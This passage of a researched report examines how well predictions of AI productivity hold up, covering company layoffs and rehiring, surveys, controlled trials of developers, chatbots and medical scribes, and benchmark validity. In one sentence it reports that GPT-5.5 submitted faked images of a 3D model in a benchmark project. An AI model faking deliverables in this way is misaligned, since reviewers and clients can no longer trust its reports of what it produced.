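Block's profits since then are a limited test of its decision. If gross profit had stayed at $2.87 billion, gross profit per employee would have risen from about $287,000 a quarter to about $478,000 without any contribution from AI. Lower payroll also raises net profit immediately, whereas neglected maintenance or a delayed product may take a year or more to affect sales. Comparing outages, complaint resolution times and the pace of product releases with 2025 would be more informative. If the decision turns out badly, Block will find it much harder to reverse than Commonwealth Bank did, because it would have to recruit thousands of people, and many of its former employees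 will have found other jobs.

### IBM and Salesforce

IBM's human-resources agent is probably the best-known case of early delegation that held up. In May 2023 the chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that AI and automation could replace about 30% of IBM's 26,000 back-office jobs within five years, and that the company would slow or suspend hiring for such roles. IBM was acting on a forecast, but it could easily resume hiring. Two years later Krishna said that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human-resources employees, while IBM's total employment had grown.

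Al Habtoor Research Centre reports that IBM has automated about 94% of routine human-resources requests. It treats the case as a reversal because IBM later announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States after concluding that AI could not safely handle the remaining requests. That reading is doubtful, because the hiring plan covers IBM's whole American business, including software developers, and IBM could carry it out while keeping routine human-resources requests automated.

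The delegation therefore seems to have lasted, although the effect on jobs after two years was far smaller than Krishna's five-year forecast implied. The 94% figure depends on which requests IBM counts as routine, and it doesn't measure how often the agent is wrong or how much time employees spend rephrasing their questions.

Salesforce, which sells business software, reported a much larger change. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000, according to SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals. AI agents were handling half of customer interactions, and support costs had fallen 17% since early that year. If the agents were already handling that share when Salesforce made the cuts, the company acted at least partly on demonstrated capability, so this is an example of successful delegation but not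 of early delegation.

A 44% cut in staff would normally save more than 17%. Perhaps the full savings hadn't appeared yet, the remaining employees earned more, or the agents were expensive. Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so Benioff had a commercial reason to present its own use of them as a success.

### Which cases become public

A reversal is more likely to be reported than a system that is still answering routine questions in its third year. Reversals also become public for reasons unrelated to how typical they are. A union publicly contested Commonwealth Bank's figures, and Ford described its mistake on a press call in the week it topped a quality ranking. Other reversals may go unreported. Lucy Beaumont of the talent-assessment company SHL told Bussewitz that companies may keep quiet about a reversal when shareholders had welcomed the original cuts. These cases can therefore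 show how early delegation goes wrong, but not how often it does.

Many of these cases are hard to interpret because they lack baselines. Klarna is a partial exception, since it reported the change in repeat inquiries and has published its customer-service cost per transaction over time. Commonwealth Bank gave a count of calls, which the union disputed and which doesn't show whether the bot solved customers' problems. A company that hires again may be correcting a mistake about AI, serving more customers, or replacing people it should have kept regardless of how well the AI worked.

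### How many workers report being asked back

Surveys of workers and managers provide estimates of how common reversals are. The most widely quoted figure comes from the SHL survey cited earlier. SHL paid the research firm Propeller Insights to run it online in June and July 2026, and SmarterArticles gives the sample as 1,029 people in the United States and 1,007 in Britain. Of the Americans, 19.1% said they had personally lost a job to AI and then been asked to return by the same employer, as did 13% of the British.

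The headline of Hong's article misreports this as nearly 20% of the workers *whom AI replaced*. The 19.1% is a share of all American respondents. That is a far bigger claim, and too big to be true of American workers generally. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so employers would have had to replace some 30 million of them with AI and then invite them back. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* (James and Pendell) cites official figures of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges, for all reasons, in March 2026. At that rate, American employers dismiss about 23 million people a year. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 176,000 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January 2025 and October 2026. That count misses many cuts, but almost certainly not 99% of them.

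Another survey also suggests that the true figure is much lower. In February 2026 Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed Americans, and those who had been through a layoff explained in their own words why they lost the job. 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm, reports that only 1% named AI or automation as the main reason. Workers don't always know why an employer dismissed them, but 1% and 19.1% are unlikely to both be roughly right. Some of SHL's respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, and some may have answered carelessly. This group's answers about the pay and security they would want before returning are doubtful for the same reasons. SHL sells staff assessments to employers, and it presents the results as a reason to assess people before automating their jobs.

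### How many managers report restoring jobs

Surveys of managers give more believable figures, mostly around a third. Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire, reports that three in ten managers who eliminated positions after implementing AI have since added them back. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* shortens this to three in ten employers, which wrongly includes employers that never cut anyone. The share was 32% in the firm's July survey, and Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* gives 34% for Canada. The managers were reporting on the same or similar roles, so the people who filled them may not have been the ones who left.

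Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, also reported 32%. HRTech Edge reports that 23% of the companies in its survey that had made layoffs based them on general assumptions about AI.

Careerminds, which sells services to employers that are dismissing people, surveyed 600 human-resources leaders in February 2026, all of whom had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, according to Innovative Human Capital. Of these, 35.6% had rehired for over half of the roles they cut, and 52.1% had begun rehiring within six months, according to Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. The speed partly reflects the choice of respondents, since someone whose layoffs were all in the past year can't yet report a reversal that took two years. The results are also more favorable to AI than that headline suggests, since 21.4% said that AI had fully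 replaced roles without operational problems, and another 66.1% said that it had successfully replaced some.

These percentages leave out employers who didn't cut staff, who are probably the majority. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites an October 2025 Gartner survey of 321 customer-service leaders, only 20% of whom had reduced headcount because of AI.

Several other numbers often cited alongside these are forecasts. Gartner predicted in February 2026 that half of the companies that cut customer-service staff because of AI would rehire by 2027. *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* (Tilo, 2026) reports that in September Gartner predicted employers would need by 2029 to rehire 30% of the people they had replaced with AI. Forrester's claim that employers will reverse half of AI layoffs is also a prediction, although Stan also reports Forrester's finding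 that 55% of employers regret such cuts. Both firms sell advice to the companies their predictions are about.

### Why employers rehire

Managers' explanations suggest that AI's shortcomings are only part of the reason companies restored roles. Of the managers in Robert Half's July survey who had done so, 40% said the job required knowledge of the organization that AI could not replace, and 38% said it needed more human oversight than expected. But 39% cited increased business demand. Respondents could give several reasons, so the survey doesn't show how many would have rehired if demand had stayed flat.

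Employers also rehire some of the people they lay off for reasons unrelated to AI. Visier, a firm that analyzes employment records, finds that about 5.3% of laid-off workers normally return to the same employer, according to People Matters, and that the rate rose in 2025. This rate is not directly comparable to the "one third" in the other surveys, because Visier counts workers while they count managers or companies. If each laid-off worker independently had a 5.3% chance of returning, an employer that dismissed seven people would have about a 32% chance of rehiring at least one. A manager who restored one position out of seven could truthfully say that the company had added roles back. Much of the "one third" could therefore be ordinary rehiring.

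Careerminds' 35.6% is harder to explain this way, because it counts only employers that refilled more than half of the roles they had cut. But it still matters whether AI was the real reason for the layoffs. NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, reports on a survey of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume.org, a résumé service, in which 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble. When such a company hires again because its finances have recovered, the rehiring will look like a failure of AI, even though AI never took over the work.

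## Controlled experiments: predicted against measured gains

The companies in these cases rarely recorded what they expected from AI in a form that anyone could check later. In an experiment, researchers can ask people to predict how long a task will take with and without AI, randomly assign them to do it one way or the other, and then time the work. People should make their predictions before the assignment, because someone who already knows they must work without AI may judge the task differently. The researchers should also define in advance what counts as finishing the task, because AI can change what people produce as well as how fast they work. For example, a programmer who writes twice as much code to do the same job has not become twice as productive.

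### Sixteen developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for METR that followed this procedure. The participants were 16 experienced open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. Developers could use any AI tools they liked on 136 tasks and no generative AI on the other 110. Most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. Developers usually recorded their screens and reported how long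 each task took, including any changes that a reviewer asked for.

The developers in METR's study predicted that AI would shorten their tasks by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. After the study, they estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. METR had also described the design to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered to pay them more for more accurate predictions. The economists predicted savings of 39% and the machine-learning experts 38%, so both groups were further off than the developers.

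The developers' predictions correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so they could usually tell a long task from a short one, but they misjudged how much difference AI would make. A manager who has learned to trust an engineer's estimates of ordinary work therefore can't assume that the engineer's estimates of the time AI will save are equally good.

Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers already knew the code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked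 unwritten knowledge about the projects, its output was unreliable, and the developers were overoptimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it didn't help.

The trial had only sixteen developers, and the 95% confidence interval for its effect on task time runs from 2% to 39% longer. A reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, puts the probability of a slowdown at between 66% and 79%. It also estimates that if the effect varied between settings as much as effects in medical and economic trials do, repeated trials could find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking almost three times as long. The slowdown is therefore less certain than the 19% estimate alone would imply. The error in the developers' forecast is better established, because they predicted 24% shorter times and even the favorable end of the trial's own interval is 2% longer.

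The trial's measurement of AI is now mainly of historical interest. Becker and colleagues warned that more reliable systems might well speed up the same developers, and that even the tools of early 2025 might save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. The trial is still important as evidence about forecasts, because both the users and the experts were confident and wrong about tools they could already try.

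### Measuring newer tools

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer, so neither estimate rules out AI having no effect.

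METR (2026) nevertheless considers these figures a likely lower bound on the real gain, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the other seven. With AI, the ten tasks would take 17 hours instead of 20, a saving of 15%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be zero.

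This reasoning assumes that developers know which tasks AI would speed up most. They misjudged the average effect in early 2025, so they may also misjudge individual tasks. The study had other problems, which may not all bias the result in the same direction. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline to take part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Based on conversations with participants, METR believes AI sped up developers more by early 2026 than in early 2025, but it considers the data only very weak evidence of how much more.

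Researchers can avoid the selection problem by giving everyone the same task and some form of AI. The pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

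With this design, participants have no tasks to hold back and no reason to fear having to work without AI. But it can't measure how much either model adds to what people could do alone, and it covers only one task, whose result is easy to score. For an employer, the pilot mainly shows how quickly a measurement can go out of date. Researchers can also study the records of a company that uses AI heavily, though for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

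### Simple tasks and the speedup illusion

People can overestimate how much time AI will save them even on tasks much simpler than software projects, such as adding two numbers or finding a spelling mistake. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, tested this with 1,237 participants and 24 tasks that people can finish in under five minutes. Of the participants, 401 predicted how long the tasks would take, and 836 did them, either alone or with a chatbot. The predictions for working alone were accurate on average. With the chatbot, people took 58 seconds longer than predicted, an error the researchers call the speedup illusion. The chatbot saved a significant amount of time on only three of the 24 tasks.

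*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), by the same team, reports a larger set of studies with 2,691 participants in all. One study has almost the same design, with 600 people predicting and 1,001 doing the tasks. The predictors expected the tasks to take 99 seconds alone and 43 seconds with AI, a saving of 56 seconds. The measured averages were 94 and 86 seconds, a saving of about eight seconds that was not statistically significant.

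The two papers appear to describe separate rounds of data collection, because the numbers of participants and some of the tasks differ. Participants had to name ten Olympic medalists in one and five in the other. Some people may have taken part in both, since the team recruited on the same online platform each time. The second result is a useful repetition, but independent confirmation would require another team.

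People seem to have overlooked the work involved in using the chatbot. In the larger study, they spent an average of 49 seconds writing prompts and 38 seconds reading and using the answers. On the easier tasks, this made people slower with AI than without it (70 seconds against 60). Unlike most workplaces, that study required people in the AI group to consult the chatbot even for sums like 27 + 56. But when the team let other participants choose, they still used it on 38% of the easier tasks, and the team found no significant time saving overall.

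The chatbot ran GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Its age matters less on tasks this short, because it needed only about three seconds to answer in the first study. A better model could still reduce the reading time, since GPT-4o's long, abstract answers to a logic problem made people much slower than they were on their own. The illusion is an error about the size of the saving, since AI did save time on some longer tasks, including 81 seconds on editing a long text.

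Experience did not correct the error. Yu and colleagues had some of another 592 people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose how to do two easy tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The AI group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The experiment covered only one session, and people may learn more over months. If the effect persists, participants in a pilot who are asked whether the tool saves time will tend to answer more favorably the more they use it, whether or not it saves any.

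### Doctors' notes and the vendor's five minutes

Developers and survey participants predicted their own time savings, but the prediction for AI scribes, which listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note, came from a vendor. Microsoft advertised savings of five minutes per encounter. For *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's scribe, DAX, to a competitor called Nabla, or to their usual practice. The trial covered 72,000 patient encounters, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*.

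Nabla reduced the time physicians spent on each note by 9.5% compared with usual care (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The estimated reduction for DAX was 1.7%, with an interval from 9.4% less time to 5.9% more. eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports these savings as 23 seconds per note for Nabla and 5 for DAX.

These figures imply that a note originally took the physicians about four or five minutes. Saving five minutes per encounter would therefore have meant eliminating note-writing time entirely, unless the saving included other work. Either way, a hospital that multiplied five minutes by its number of visits would have badly overestimated how many more patients it could schedule.

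The physicians also used the scribes in only about 30% to 34% of visits, as Lobentanzer notes in his review of the trial, and about 15% of physicians given a scribe never used it. If the whole saving came from visits with a scribe, Nabla saved roughly 70 seconds per use and DAX about 15 seconds. These figures are a better estimate of what the scribes can do than the lower average across all visits, which is the saving the hospital got.

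Other evidence on scribes shows how much the result depends on the comparison. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users' time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes, while non-users' time also fell, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes. A before-and-after comparison of the users gives a saving of 30 seconds per note, but subtracting the non-users' improvement leaves only about 12. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a far larger effect in simulated consultations, where a scribe cut documentation time by 69%, although the total length of the visit did not change significantly.

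Some results in real clinics are larger. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* describes another randomized trial, in which documentation time fell by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) a day. That would be about a minute per patient for a doctor who sees 20 patients a day.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports that both scribes at UCLA significantly reduced physicians' task load, a measure of how demanding they found the work. DAX did so even though it had no significant effect on time. A hospital could reasonably pay for a scribe to make its doctors' work less exhausting, but this result would not justify employing fewer doctors.

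### Gains that users underestimated

People don't always overestimate how much AI helps. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, developers who had the tool finished a programming exercise 56% faster than those who didn't. When asked how much it had helped, they estimated about 35% on average. The confidence interval for the measured gain, 21% to 89%, includes 35%, so their estimate may have been more accurate than the averages suggest, but they didn't exaggerate the gain as METR's developers did.

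The exercise explains much of the contrast between the two trials. The developers in the Copilot trial all wrote the same small, basic web server in JavaScript. They had no existing code to understand, and they could check their work with automatic tests. Becker and colleagues add that the training data for AI models probably included many similar programs.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that this result was the productivity figure its sources repeated most often. GitHub's own researchers had obtained it from 95 developers in a single two-hour exercise. A company that applied it to its whole software department would have been using a sound measurement of one small task to forecast very different work.

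Workplace studies have found smaller but still considerable gains. Lobentanzer describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by an average of 15%. Less experienced and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most experienced gained little and sometimes gave slightly worse service. In field experiments, developers with Copilot completed an estimated 13% to 22% more pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review) per week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at the consulting firm Accenture. However, few of the developers used the tool as assigned, and the researchers stress that the figures are imprecise.

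These workplace studies show that AI can provide benefits in ordinary use, but unlike METR's first trial, they did not test a forecast. With the support assistant's 15% gain, an employer that had expected 10% would have done better than planned, while one that had expected 50% and dismissed a third of its agents would have been short-staffed.

### Why predictions miss

Most obviously, people's predictions leave out the time they spend instructing the AI and dealing with its output, as at the hypothetical wholesaler. It is easier to imagine a chatbot producing a summary in three seconds than to imagine checking that summary against the original. Lobentanzer connects such errors to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own plans will take. But the planning fallacy can't fully explain them, because Yu and colleagues' participants accurately predicted how long their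 unaided work would take. Their predictions were wrong only when they imagined having an AI's help, and they expected much less from the help of a highly intelligent person.

In all of these experiments, people worked with AI or checked its output. A forecast based on these trials would therefore be too pessimistic for a system reliable enough to go unchecked.

If a forecast ignores both checking time and partial use, the two errors multiply. Suppose a manager expects AI to cut the time for writing a letter from ten minutes to two, a saving of eight. If checking takes three minutes, the saving falls to five. If staff use the tool for only a third of their letters, the average saving per letter is about 1.7 minutes, roughly a fifth of what the manager expected. Training might increase use, but staff might then also use the tool for letters it suits less well, so the manager can't assume that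 tripling use would triple the saving.

Forecasts also go wrong because people predict one thing and measure another. In METR's first trial, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted task time, even though they took longer to finish the tasks. A company that counted lines of code would have judged the tool a success. Counting pull requests has a similar weakness, since developers can split the same work into more of them. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 studies and reports on AI coding assistants, finds that the reported effects are often positive but depend on how researchers measure productivity.

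Accurate time measurements can still mislead if AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR distinguishes between the gain on the tasks people did before, the gain on the tasks they do now, and the gain in the value of their work. Suppose an analyst uses AI to make a chart in five minutes that would have taken two hours by hand. The analyst is 24 times as fast on that chart. But if nobody would have made it by hand, the company has gained a chart of modest value and hasn't saved two hours of the analyst's time.

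Finally, an average gain is a poor forecast for a particular team. Efficient physicians gain little from a scribe because they have little time to save, and METR's developers lost more time on the tasks they knew best. If experience reduces the benefit, an employer that stops hiring beginners because of the support agents' 15% gain would be keeping the people whom the assistant helped least, and its own gain could fall short of the forecast. Lobentanzer's review finds that clinical systems for detecting sepsis or recommending cancer treatments were also less accurate than expected, so the problem extends beyond estimates of time.

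### Why users' own reports are not proof

An organization that has no controlled trial will often ask its staff how much time AI saves them. This question is harder than it looks because staff must estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The developers in METR's study also reported their own working times, but they only had to say how long a task had taken, and random assignment provided the comparison. When METR asked them at the end of the study to estimate AI's effect themselves, they said it had saved them time, although it had slowed them down.

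Physicians also have difficulty judging whether AI saves them time. In a study of 252 physicians that Lobentanzer reviews, 86.5% believed that an AI scribe had reduced their documentation time. Records showed that heavier use was associated with somewhat less documentation time, but the physicians who perceived a saving were no more likely than the others to have had one.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* is a weaker example of such a mismatch. Most users reported saving hours a week, while system logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, which is more than an hour over a five-day week. However, the survey also asked about work outside clinic hours and included everyone in the pilot, whereas the logs covered only those who used the scribe a lot.

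One likely reason for these errors is that people confuse less effort with less time. The first study by Yu and colleagues found that AI made the tasks feel easier but did not make them faster overall. Employees can therefore be sincere when they say a tool helps, and right that it makes their day less tiring, even if it saves them almost no time.

An employer also can't apply a standard discount to what employees say, because the Copilot developers reported too small a gain and METR's developers reported one that didn't exist. In METR's May 2026 survey, 349 technical workers reported that AI had increased the value of their work, with median answers of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain was so large. The true gain may well have been substantial, as AI had improved a great deal since the first trial, but the survey can't show its size. To measure it, an employer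 would need staff to do some comparable tasks without AI, which METR found that many developers are no longer willing to do.

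## Validation studies: how well claims, benchmarks and trends predict performance in use

Forecasts of how well an AI system will perform usually rest on the developer's own figures, benchmark scores or a trend in those scores. Researchers have compared forecasts of each kind with later or independent measurements.

### Developers' own figures

In an external validation, researchers test a model on cases from an organization that didn't help develop it. Developers can't do this themselves, and their own test cases tend to resemble the ones the model learned from.

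The Epic Sepsis Model predates the current generation of AI. Epic sells electronic records software to hospitals, and its model scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an accuracy score between 0.76 and 0.83. Lobentanzer describes an external validation covering 38,455 hospital stays at a large academic health system, in which the score was 0.63.

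This score, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), measures how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Epic's figures imply that its model would rank 76 to 83 of every 100 such pairs correctly, but it ranked only 63 correctly. That is 13 more than chance, half the 26 implied by Epic's lowest figure.

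An AUROC doesn't show how many patients with sepsis a hospital would catch, because that depends on how high a score must be to trigger an alert. At a threshold a hospital might use, the model caught 33% of them. Lobentanzer attributes some of the difference between Epic's figures and the measured ones to how Epic evaluated the model. For example, a model will look better if its developer counts alerts about patients doctors are already treating, although those alerts come too late to help.

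The evidence on IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, is harder to interpret. IBM publicized agreement as high as 96% between Watson and a panel of specialists on lung cancer cases. A later Korean study found 48.9% agreement, but on colon cancer, so the two figures don't show how much IBM had exaggerated. The variation within the Korean study is more useful, because agreement fell to about 20% among patients aged 70 and older. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would therefore have seen much lower agreement than the study's average. Agreement rose to 65.8% when the researchers also counted treatments that Watson had listed only "for consideration". Local guidelines and insurers' coverage rules also differed from those underlying Watson's recommendations. Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure of quality, since the doctors may be wrong.

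Epoch AI, a research institute, has tested current systems on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A later report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covers six models, including the successors of those two. The successors scored highest on Epoch's index of general capability, but none of the six models met the employee standard.

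A score of 65% means that the models met about two thirds of the grading criteria, not that they finished two thirds of the tasks. A research plan that meets two thirds of the criteria may save a researcher a day's work, or it may have to be redone from scratch. The tasks also come from one small organization whose staff know AI unusually well. Still, these are among the strongest models available, and Epoch could not tell from their rank on a general index whether it could hand over its work to them.

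### What a benchmark score leaves out

Most kinds of work have no suitable benchmark, so most employers who rely on one are relying on a test of different work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of 18,797 work tasks and finds that the benchmarks cover 924 of them, or about 5%. Only 208 of 923 occupations have at least one task with five or more test questions. Coverage is best in computing and mathematics (29 of 36 occupations) and much lower among healthcare practitioners (12 of 89). Mercor recruits experts to help train and test AI, so it benefits if developers want more benchmarks. Its map also leaves out benchmarks on which AI already scores close to the maximum, so AI may do some of the uncovered tasks well.

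Even when a benchmark covers the work, its average score doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose a system enters 97% of the hypothetical wholesaler's 9,000 monthly invoices correctly. If all 270 mistakes are on invoices from one supplier that uses an unusual layout, a clerk can handle that supplier's invoices and leave the rest to the system. But if the mistakes could be in any invoice, the clerks have to check all 9,000 to find them.

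*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, measured this kind of inconsistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The study tested 18 models on 544 questions, arranged in families of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, these five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Given four tries, all five could succeed at least once on every family, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

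About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped models far less than it did on text. An office that gives a system scanned invoices can therefore expect more errors than one whose suppliers send data files.

The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers chose as its original questions only those that at least one of five earlier models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries. But the exam may be too lenient as a guide to office work, because each question needs only a single answer. If a system gets each step of a ten-step task right 97% of the time, and errors are independent, it will complete the whole task correctly only 74% of the time.

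The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 entire freelance projects, all real, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours for each. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the index. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%.

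Better models account for only part of this sixfold increase. In the new setup, a second AI agent reviews the work as a demanding client would and returns it for changes until it approves the work or the budget runs out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project instead of $50, because it costs more to run. An employer that buys the same model without the second agent may get a lower success rate. American export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

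The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human reviewers with AI. Its AI judges ranked the systems in roughly the right order but scored GPT-5.5 nearly three times too high and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times too high, although the researchers had calibrated the judges on older models. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the model itself. A company that uses one AI system to check whether another is ready could therefore overestimate both systems.

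Benchmark scores might predict performance in use better if they showed which demands a system can meet. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare AI to a high jumper. If we know that an athlete can clear two meters, we can predict failure at three. A success rate of 85% is much less useful unless we also know how high the bar was.

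Their method starts with 18 capabilities, such as working memory. An AI model rates, from 0 to 5, how much of each capability every benchmark question demands. The researchers then use a system's right and wrong answers to infer how demanding a question has to be before the system fails. They also had 410 employees in six fields rate how important the same capabilities are in their own work. The researchers combine the two results to score how well a system suits a job. When a new model comes out, only its capabilities need to be measured, because the job has usually changed little.

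Prunty and colleagues argue that a less accurate system with predictable failures can be easier to deploy than a more accurate one with unpredictable failures, as with the wholesaler's odd supplier. But their suitability score doesn't yet show an employer where the failures will occur. The employees rated how important each capability is, not how much of it the job requires, so an excellent memory can make up for poor perception in the score, even though memory is little help to a clerk who can't read an invoice.

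The researchers checked that the method recovers the right profile on artificial test-takers, which is a sensible first step but doesn't establish that the scores predict performance at work. They recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to pilot, but not as a replacement for the pilot. They also found that AI systems varied more across capabilities than across model families. If that holds more widely, the method will be more useful for choosing tasks than for choosing vendors.

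### Forecasts of better models

People who forecast AI test scores have recently guessed too low more often than too high. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test whose puzzles people can solve without special training. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. By November, ARC Prize had verified a score of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup. A manager who had concluded in March that AI couldn't solve such problems would have been wrong within eight months. The same model scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so anyone using such a score to predict performance at work also needs to know how the testers ran the model.

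Cotra's forecast for 2026, described earlier, was too low even though Cotra assumed faster progress than the long-term trend. That trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra gave only a 20% chance to a horizon above about 40 hours. In February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job with AI. It failed every task, and Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. In October, the best models scored 65% on a larger and different set of tasks. The results aren't directly comparable, but the change seems to have come much sooner than the end of the decade.

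Other forecasters have brought their dates forward. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* about very rapid AI progress, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All of the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. A study of AI research at Anthropic prompted similar changes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that AI was already much better at AI research than Davidson had realized, and was improving faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged progress to be several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

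These people now expect AI researchers to be replaceable in 2027. Their revised forecast is evidence that recent progress surprised them, but it doesn't show that the new date is right.

Forecasts have also been too optimistic. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run, so progress had sped up, but without the large jump those arguments had suggested. These checks all come from people who chose to review their own predictions in public. A tournament in which many people answer the same questions and an organizer scores every forecast would better show how large the typical error is.

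The researcher Ege Erdil expects a slower transition. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion (rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress) that would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Rapid progress on benchmarks doesn't refute this view, because full automation includes jobs that bear little resemblance to AI research, and a system could replace the best AI researchers years before it could replace everyone else. The Remote Labor Index is compatible with either forecast, because a score that has risen sixfold but is still only 16% could keep rising quickly or stall on the harder projects.

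### Why the trend is hard to read

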